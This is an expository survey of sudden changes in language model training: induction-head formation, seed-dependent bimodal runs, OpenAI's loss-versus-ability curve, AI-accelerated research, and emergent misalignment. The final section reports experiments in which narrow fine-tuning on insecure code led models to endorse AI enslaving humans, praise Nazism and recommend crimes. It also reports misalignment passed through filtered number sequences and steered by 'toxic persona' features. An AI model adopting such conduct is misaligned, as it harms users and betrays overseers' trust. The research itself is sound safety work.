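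Removing heads one at a time can also mislead us, this time because other heads can make up for the one removed. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained small two-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one of the characters for the model to label. Accuracy reached 99.99%. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other head in the second layer made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head reached 98% accuracy when all the others in its layer were off, and the others together did about as well without it. Testing the heads one at a time could therefore wrongly suggest that none of them mattered.

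### Why nothing happens for so long

Singh and colleagues' models spent a long time at 50% accuracy. They had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt, but not which one was right. The loss then fell suddenly as they learned to use the right label.

To find out why, the researchers used a method they call clamping, which holds parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training while the rest learns. Supplying a perfect previous-token pattern didn't remove the plateau. They identified three parts that had to develop together: looking at the previous token and passing it on, matching the current token with that record, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly from the beginning when only the copying was left to learn, and it also fell much more smoothly when only the matching was left.

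Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to learn three vectors, but three numbers are enough to show the idea. Let a, b and c start at 0.1, and let training minimise

loss = ½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent then changes a at the rate (1 − abc) · bc. At first bc is only 0.01, so a hardly changes, and b and c change slowly for the same reason. With time scaled so that this is the exact rate, the product abc takes about 8.1 units to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only another 1.4 to reach 0.73. If b and c are fixed at 1 from the start, changing a alone raises the product from 0.1 to 0.73 in 1.2 units, and the rise is fastest at the beginning.

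The rapid rise happens because each number changes faster as the other two grow, not because of any special update. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a similar system with three parameters and proves that, under its assumptions, they always develop in the same order. When the prompt contains many examples, the time this takes grows roughly with the square of their number.

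Dividing the skill into parts also lets us answer some contrastive questions. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, the model took longer to learn the matching but not the copying. Using more labels had the opposite effect. Both changes delayed the jump. We can therefore say that a run with many labels jumped later than one with few because the model took longer to learn the copying.

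Baherwani and colleagues created an even simpler test, in which they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. The input is a row of 16 random bits, and the model has to produce another 16. Each output bit depends on a different set of three input bits, and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The sets stay the same throughout a training run.

Each output bit depends jointly on three input bits. A model that has found two of them can still only guess, because the third is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone. For each output there are 560 possible sets of three. A transformer with one layer and eight heads made no visible progress for long periods, and then its loss fell in sudden drops, each corresponding to one more output bit learned. During one drop, between updates 2,500 and 3,000, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending, between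 them, to the right inputs.

The researchers then trained the model again with a bonus added to the attention scores of the relevant input bits. The plateau disappeared, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. On a harder version with eight relevant bits for each output, the model had made almost no progress after 10,000 updates without help, but it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 when given the right attention pattern.

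In this task, the whole delay comes from learning which bits to attend to. The evidence is less direct for language models, because an induction head's attention depends on the content of the text, while the relevant bits in this task are always in the same places. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also note that their Pythia models all have fewer than a billion parameters and that the skills they studied are elementary.

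### Two groups of runs

The number of labels can't explain why two runs differ if they have the same data, size and settings and only the seed is different. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* shows how much such seed differences matter for claims about jumps. The researchers trained 200 addition models at each size on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. The results fell into a high and a low group, and the researchers then examined how this split affects a graph of ability against size.

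Suppose, for illustration, that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model | Share of runs that succeed | Most common score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 5% | 31% |
| Second | 45% | 5% | 43% |
| Third | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| Largest | 75% | 90% | 69% |

The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second model and the third, even though the share of successful runs rises by 15 points at every step. Someone who trains one model of each size might see a jump anywhere, or even a fall. The average score rises smoothly, but it doesn't show that each run either has the skill or lacks it, with no run scoring anywhere near 56%.

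The real addition models behaved much like this. Their most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% mostly changed gradually. The one real threshold was at three layers, where the high group first appeared, well before most runs succeeded. Anyone who looked for the minimum size by training one model at each scale would probably have overestimated it.

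The researchers also trained 250 models at each size on a second task, counting from one number to another. They could pick one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. A seed has no special meaning across sizes, because it produces unrelated starting weights for small and large models. As the models became wider, the average score first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but there were fewer of them over part of the range.

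Sometimes the two groups have learned different rules. In a test of English grammar, models had to turn statements into questions. The correct rule for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is to move the main verb's auxiliary, "does", to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the wrong answer here but works on every question in the training data. Of 80 models with six layers, most scored 100% on the sentences that distinguish the rules and some scored 0%. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, which suggests they applied neither rule consistently.

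Training a large language model from scratch 80 times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. They made 80 versions, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training them on news articles mixed with questions from the MMLU benchmark. With 5% MMLU in the mixture, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another scoring 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or above. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level with only 10% MMLU.

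Replacing only the last layers produces less variety than training from scratch. The jump is also less impressive than it sounds, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25%. The low group had not learned the format of a multiple-choice answer. But the two groups also appeared in the loss, so they are not just a product of the scoring.

### Why this seed, at this step?

We know what copying consists of and have a good idea of what delays it. We still have to explain why one Pythia run learned to copy a string early in training while another of the same size learned it late or never.

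Chance plays a smaller part in the formation of the induction heads themselves. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with different batch sizes B and context sizes C (the number of tokens in each piece of text), and found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

updates. For a batch of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this is about 2,800 updates. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed times, and held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, whose size made no significant difference. When the researchers repeated six of the configurations with two more seeds, the times barely changed.

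This seems to contradict Baherwani and colleagues, who found that timing depended on both size and seed, but the two studies measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues measured whether the best head had the right attention pattern on repeated random tokens. Baherwani and colleagues measured whether the whole model gave the right answer on a particular text, which requires other heads as well and can happen much later. Probably the first induction heads form on a predictable schedule, and the seed has more influence on how the model uses them. *PolyPythias* likewise found that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

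Some training examples affect the formation of induction heads more than others. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each example contributed to these heads in four Pythia models, then retrained the models to test these estimates. The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including computer code and meaningless strings. Removing these examples, which made up at most 10% of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating the examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect.

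Influential examples occurred evenly throughout training, with no cluster before the jump. Examples from earlier or later in the run worked just as well when Chen and colleagues moved them into the critical period. The heads continued to develop even when the model learned from only 5% of the examples during that period. So the timing can't depend on one decisive batch, and we couldn't identify any single update as the cause.

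Starting weights are a better candidate. Baherwani and colleagues suspect that each head searches for a useful pattern more or less independently, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. If each head had a 1% chance of success in every 1,000 updates, a model with 8 heads would need about 13,000 updates on average and one with 64 heads about 2,000. This would explain why larger models tend to learn sooner but, as with the mayor's paresis, it would not explain why one particular run was lucky.

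Singh and colleagues trained their model several times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head switched on. The head that learned fastest on its own was also the one that became strongest in the full network, so the starting weights had apparently given it an advantage. The rest of the order was harder to explain, because the second head to develop in the full network was one of the slowest on its own. The first head's progress may have helped it develop sooner in the full network.

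Nobody has yet explained why each Pythia run learns to copy when it does. An explanation exists, because the seed and the data determine the timing. To get closer to it, researchers would have to vary the starting weights and the order of the data separately and see which changes when copying abruptly appears.

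## Falling prediction error and unforeseen capabilities in OpenAI's models

The bump that induction heads make in the loss curve is unusual, because loss falls smoothly for most of a large training run. Developers find out what the model can do by trying it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, compares loss with ability over several generations of models. The loss fell modestly, while the models gained abilities that he says were not at all obvious in advance.

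### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tests its base models, which have finished pretraining (the long first stage of next-token prediction) but have had no further training. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test data are a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which OpenAI holds out of training. The tests measure log-perplexity, another name for the loss.

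The table's middle column is e raised to the power of minus the loss. It is a kind of average (the geometric mean) of the probabilities the model gives to the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
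| below 0.8 | over 45% | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 50–51% | unknown |

Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before answering. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the published curve starts with GPT-3.5, and that Pachocki concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

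The most striking claim is about open problems in mathematics, which OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. But 0.76 is the loss of the first model that succeeded, so the change could have come anywhere between that figure and the previous model's loss. A nearly correct proof also doesn't settle an open problem, so the models may have been getting closer to correct proofs for some time before the first one worked.

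Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can monitor AI systems better.

He also lists four weaknesses of the measure, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces the list. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't directly correspond to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because some of the text is unpredictable.

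### A smooth total made of sudden parts

Michaud, Liu and colleagues offered an explanation of how abilities can appear suddenly under a smooth curve in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that what a network learns comes in separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Some skills are useful all the time and others very rarely. If we number them from the most used to the least used, skill k is needed for a share of the text proportional to

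k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive number. The network learns the skills in that order, because the common ones reduce the loss most.

Suppose for simplicity that each token needs exactly one skill, and that lacking it adds 1 to the loss on that token. After the network has learned n skills, the avoidable loss is the share of tokens that need a skill it hasn't learned yet. For large n, we can replace the sum over the remaining skills with an integral:

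∫ₙ^∞ x^−(α+1) dx = n^−α / α.

So the avoidable loss falls as n^−α, which is a smooth power law, although each skill arrives all at once.

If α is 1, skill k is needed for a share 0.608/k² of the tokens. (The constant makes the shares add up to 1.) Doubling the number of skills then roughly halves the avoidable loss:

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss, averaged over all tokens | Fall in the average when the next skill arrives |
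|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0060 | 0.00006 |
| 200 | 0.0030 | 0.000015 |

When the network learns its 101st skill, the loss on the tokens that need it falls by 1, but the average loss falls by 0.00006, which is too little to notice on a graph. The steady average therefore hides jumps in individual skills, the reverse of the arithmetic tests, where a jump in the score hid steady improvement on individual digits.

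We can calculate the average loss if we know the skills and their frequencies, but we can't work backwards to identify the skills. In the example, an avoidable loss of 0.006 implies that the network has learned about 100 skills, but not which ones. The 101st could be matching brackets in computer code or finding security holes, and the curve would look the same if the two were equally common. On this model, it is reasonable to predict that a lower loss will bring new abilities without knowing what they will be, which is roughly Pachocki's position.

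In this model, the number of extra skills needed for a given drop in loss also depends on the floor, which nobody knows. Suppose α is 1 and the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.69. If the floor is 0.3, the avoidable loss falls from 0.46 to 0.39, which takes about 18% more skills. If the floor is 0.6, the avoidable loss falls from 0.16 to 0.09, which takes about 78% more. Pachocki similarly says that near the floor, smaller gains in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

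Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a network that had to learn many sparse parity problems, some much more common in the training data than others. The network learned individual problems abruptly, while its average loss followed a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, although the researchers had built the separate skills and their frequencies into the task.

The evidence is weaker for language models. The researchers grouped tokens that would change a small model's weights in similar ways, and some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. As models grew, loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. The researchers suggest that loss may fall gradually when a prediction draws on several skills. Models also use overlapping groups of attention heads to copy different strings in context, which fits badly with the idea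 that each skill is a separate unit.

### Breakthroughs that the average conceals

If the model is even roughly right, researchers should be able to find sudden changes by splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra tried this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025).

The obvious method of following the loss on each example can miss changes in a network, because several can happen at once and their effects on one example can cancel out. If one change lowers the loss on a sentence by 0.3 while another raises it by 0.3, the loss stays flat and neither change is visible. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore picked out the main directions in which the weights moved during training, and estimated how much the movement in each direction changed the loss on each example. They then grouped the examples whose losses had changed in similar ways at similar times.

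On synthetic arithmetic and ordinary language, the method produced groups of examples that needed the same recognisable skill, and these groups had breakthroughs that the overall curve did not show. The researchers didn't have to name the skills beforehand, which is an advantage over the progress measures for grokking. They still had to interpret the groups afterwards, and the method can only find a skill if some of the test examples use it.

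That last condition is a problem for OpenAI's curve, which uses only code. A skill that rarely helps to predict the company's code will barely affect the curve, however important it is elsewhere. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticise reporting a single perplexity for held-out data that mixes many kinds of text, and measure how well models fit each of 546 domains. Similar figures for OpenAI's models might show whether mathematical text abruptly became easier to predict around the time the proofs began to appear.

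### Can loss predict ability?

The idea that abilities appear at particular losses is older than Pachocki's essay. Du, Zeng and colleagues argued for it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), based on bends they found in multiple-choice scores. They also found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss, which suggests that loss captures something that size and the amount of training data don't. However, the models they compared had the same tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and similar training data, so we can't tell from this result whether thresholds carry over from one company's models to another's.

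Forecasting the loss itself works well. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described predicting GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the compute.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted its largest Llama 3 model's score on a benchmark of science questions. Meta first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then used the relationship between that loss and accuracy in other models to predict the score. The prediction was only slightly too low, although it extrapolated over four orders of magnitude in compute. But the loss on a benchmark's correct answers is much closer to the task than the loss on a company's code.

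In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), however, Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed earlier data and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as using a different validation set, could completely alter the trend.

All of these forecasts are about existing tests. To forecast a score on mathematics problems, someone must first think of testing mathematics and have results from weaker models. Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 does not specify an ability, and a new generation of models nearly always does something new, so the forecast would be very hard to refute.

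Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming score is a partial exception, because OpenAI had also predicted that model's loss. But smaller models could already solve some of the programming problems, so OpenAI was forecasting how much an existing ability would improve. Yudkowsky seems to be right about the abilities that surprised people.

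### Doubts about the curve

Some critics question whether the curve measures the same thing for every model. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokeniser. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, note that perplexity varies systematically with the tokeniser, and propose a way to correct for this.

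Such a change could raise a model's loss per token even if its predictions were no worse. Suppose GPT-4's tokeniser cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and GPT-4's loss is 0.91 per token, or 910 in total. If the new tokeniser cuts the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has a loss of 910/950, or about 0.96 per token. So if o200k does produce fewer tokens on this code, an uncorrected curve would understate the progress made since GPT-4. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file instead of the number of tokens avoids the problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this for comparisons between companies.

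According to thezvi, Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small sample is less of a problem when every model is tested on the same files, because an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. It would be more serious if the newer models had trained on text that happened to resemble this code more closely, because their loss would then fall faster on this code than on other text.

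The best objection to using loss alone is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart and METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to roughly 6 hours between them. As thezvi points out, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger.

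Pachocki's explanation for this is that pretraining gives a model latent abilities and later training brings them out. He says that GPT-4's skill with chain-of-thought reasoning led OpenAI to train models specifically for it. He may well be right, but if a model with a loss of about 0.9 can be as limited as GPT-4 or as capable as GPT-5.2, we can learn little from the loss about what a finished product can do. The theory is also rather too easy to defend, because we can describe any ability that later training produces as one that was latent in the base model. A fairer test would be to give the same later training to several base models with different losses and see whether the ability appeared only in those with a loss below some value.

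A lower loss doesn't even guarantee that a model is right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong (2026)* shows that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity if it is more confident. Suppose there are two candidates for every token. One model always gives the right candidate a probability of 0.55, so it ranks the right one first every time and has a loss of 0.60. Another gives the right candidate 0.99 on 80% of the tokens and 0.30 on the rest. It ranks the wrong one first a fifth of the time, but its loss is only 0.25. This is unlikely to explain the mathematics results, which don't depend on confidence, but it is another reason to be careful with small differences in loss.

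### A correlation or an explanation?

The falling prediction error of OpenAI's models is correlated with the abilities on its list, but so is almost everything else about successive models. Newer models have generally used more compute, better data and better later training. Ordering the abilities by release date would also put fluent conversation before chain-of-thought reasoning and the mathematics results last. thezvi makes this objection when he asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything is always improving.

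The loss on held-out code can't give a model any ability, because it is measured on text left out of training. If OpenAI trained a model on the test code, the loss might fall well below 0.76, but nobody would expect the model to start solving open problems in mathematics. Conversely, chain-of-thought reasoning improves ability without lowering the loss.

More plausibly, the falling loss and the mathematics results have a common cause. Pretraining builds mechanisms inside the network, and some of these may help it follow the logic of both long programs and proofs. The loss could then be a reliable sign that something has changed without explaining what. We would explain the mathematics results by identifying the mechanisms and showing that they had formed, or begun to work together, before the results appeared. Researchers have done this for copying in small models, but no comparable work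 on mathematics in OpenAI's models is public.

A loss of 0.76 doesn't entail that a model can prove theorems, because many different networks could have the same loss. The loss is an average over tokens, so it leaves out how the parts of the network interact. It also doesn't explain why the mathematics results came at 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.65. The quantisation model does explain why some new skill should appear as the loss falls. But to explain why that skill was mathematics, it would need to include how often mathematical reasoning helps to predict the training text, which nobody has measured.

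Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data, with the same tokeniser, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models had similar abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity after similar later training, this would be evidence that loss is a good summary of whatever determines those abilities. If their abilities were very different, the thresholds would probably reflect the history of OpenAI's models more than anything general about loss.

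Pachocki's proposed limits might be useful even if nobody can explain why lower loss goes with greater capability. But that correlation may fail once companies have a reason to stay above a certain loss, because they could put more effort into later training, which the measure misses. A limit based on loss would therefore need to be combined with other measurements, as Pachocki proposes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date.

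### Why did progress speed up in 2026?

After the long flat stretch, OpenAI's loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and thezvi describes the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap. The rate of progress changed across many training runs, so an account of any single run can't explain it. Possible explanations include more compute, better research, and AI systems that help build their successors.

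In a footnote to his essay, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models, and he expects this contribution to grow. He thinks deep learning could change suddenly, as he saw mathematics do, with a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining possible as soon as 2027. The comparison is suggestive, but mathematicians can check a proof without training anything, whereas testing an idea about pretraining may require a large and expensive experiment.

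OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them, and people remained central to the research. These figures show that AI took over more of the work while the loss was falling. They don't show how much of the fall AI caused, because a company can automate many tasks without speeding up the one that limits its progress.

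Anthropic's models also improved faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR estimates overall that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but calls this number very uncertain.

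Even without the uncertainty, an 80% share could mean more than one thing. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as before. If the causes add up, AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, and progress without it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. But the causes may multiply, since better experimental ideas help a company more when its agents can test them quickly. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, it multiplies the speed by 1.74 and everything else multiplies it by 1.15. In that case, the effect of AI depends on what else has changed, just as the effect of patching one attention head depends on the others.

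METR leaves several other explanations open. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its rate was the long-run rate divided by 1.3, for example, then the present rate, at 1.9 times the 2023 to 2025 rate, is only about 1.5 times the long-run rate. Part of the apparent acceleration would then be due to the earlier slowness, which the growing use of AI in 2026 can't explain.

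In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate. He thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule this out. A single step could have had an ordinary cause. Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more compute than its usual trend would imply, or may have optimised more heavily for its internal benchmarks. METR's conclusion about compute is evidence against extra compute as the explanation for the whole acceleration, though one model could still have been unusually large.

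In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If a project spends half its time waiting for training runs, making the other half 12 times as fast makes the whole project less than twice as fast.

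Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying that revealing the causes would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster.

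OpenAI and METR could both be right. OpenAI was explaining a fall in its own pretraining loss, and METR was explaining faster growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores, which also depend on training after pretraining. Automation could easily have contributed more to one than to the other. To separate the causes within either company, someone would have to compare similar research projects with the same compute, with and without the newest AI tools.

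## Narrow training that changes a model's conduct in general

The jumps described so far are changes in what a model can do, but training can also change how it behaves, even on subjects that the new training data never mention. In February 2025, researchers released a preprint about a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. After this training, the model also said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful conduct that appears after training on narrow data.

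### Insecure code, harmful answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the journal version of the experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks.

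The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Some answers praised Nazi ideology, and others recommended crimes to people who had asked for ordinary advice.

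They compared these models with three controls. Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which the insecure-code models usually still refused. The third and most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user in each example asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

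The researchers chose the word "emergent" because the effect was nearly absent in weaker models, which is roughly how Wei and colleagues used the word. But others have since found the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters.

### Why no single example accounts for it

The insecure code was the same in the main experiment and the teaching control, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the examples explains it. A programmer who supplies flawed code for a security class is doing what the teacher asked, while one who puts flaws in a customer's program without saying so is careless or malicious. One flawed answer could be a mistake, but 6,000 are hard to explain that way.

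In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on continuations of number sequences, produced by a model that had been instructed to be evil. They removed those instructions before training. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which GPT-4.1, already misaligned by training on insecure code, generated the sequences. The researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with negative associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. This counts against the idea that the examples imply bad intent, because a person reading the remaining sequences would see nothing harmful or ill-intentioned in them.

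The effect of an example also depends on the examples around it, so a bad answer that helps make a model misaligned in one training mixture may have no visible effect in another. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong in health advice, but it took 75% in code.

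### One direction, many kinds of misconduct

Training a model on 6,000 examples of bad code can change its answers on politics, money and health. The evidence suggests that the training makes a much simpler change to the model than altering thousands of separate habits.

Wang and colleagues summarise work by Turner, Soligo and others (2025), who looked for the smallest change to a model that would produce the effect. They used low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The smallest version changes one weight matrix W. Where the original model computes Wx from an input x, the adapted model computes

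Wx + b(a · x),

where a and b are lists of numbers learned in training. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million. For every input, the adapter adds some multiple of the same vector b, and a determines how much. This was enough to produce emergent misalignment. Models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

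In a companion study, Soligo and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations during misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this difference to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing the direction of this difference from the activations of many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

Wang and colleagues tried to find out what such directions represent. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a sum of a few features chosen from a very long list. Each feature is a direction, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts in which it is most active. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, using 44 test prompts, and picked out 1,000 of 2.1 million features that had become more active. Then they steered the model with each one, which means adding a multiple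 of the feature's direction d to the internal values h:

h′ = h + αd.

The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other strong features related to sarcasm.

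One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad characters because imitating them makes that advice more probable, which reduces the loss. This also strengthens the characters' other habits. Reasoning models trained to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

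In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. In one of them, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering with random features from the same pool almost never had this effect, so the misalignment isn't just a general result of disturbing the model.

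However, steering shows only that a feature can cause misalignment, not that fine-tuning works the same way. Suppressing features in a misaligned model is a better test, and its results were mixed. Suppressing one feature lowered the rate of misalignment in Gemma 2 to about 1%, but some features that were good at causing misalignment were poor at removing it when suppressed. The features that fine-tuning had strengthened most also didn't have the largest effects when steered. A single toxic persona is probably too simple an explanation for the misalignment in these models.

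Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. It seems to matter that the model learns to produce the bad text as its own answer, although the style of machine-written text could also explain the difference.

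The effect is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

### When the change becomes visible

Training in these experiments changes a model gradually, and the harmful answers may become noticeable only later. Betley and colleagues tested an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family every ten updates. At first, training on secure and insecure code had similar effects on the probabilities of misaligned answers. After about 40 updates, the probabilities rose steadily in the insecure group but levelled off or fell in the secure group. By then, the two groups had already begun to write code differently.

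This is more like a change in slope than a jump. Stopping training early is also a poor remedy, because the model was still improving at the narrow task while misalignment grew.

Wang and colleagues found an earlier sign in the toxic persona feature, which became substantially more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though none of the model's test answers were misaligned at that level. But they found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, so, like the progress measures for modular addition, it may not help detect anything unfamiliar in advance.

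### A bad character or blurred characters?

By 2026, researchers had several competing explanations of what the training changes. Su, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) that models acquire a character, a stable disposition that affects how they respond to everything. They had a model instructed to be evil answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars, then trained two open models on the answers. These models became much more misaligned than models trained on merely incorrect advice. They also kept their general knowledge, whereas training on incorrect advice lowered scores on a knowledge test.

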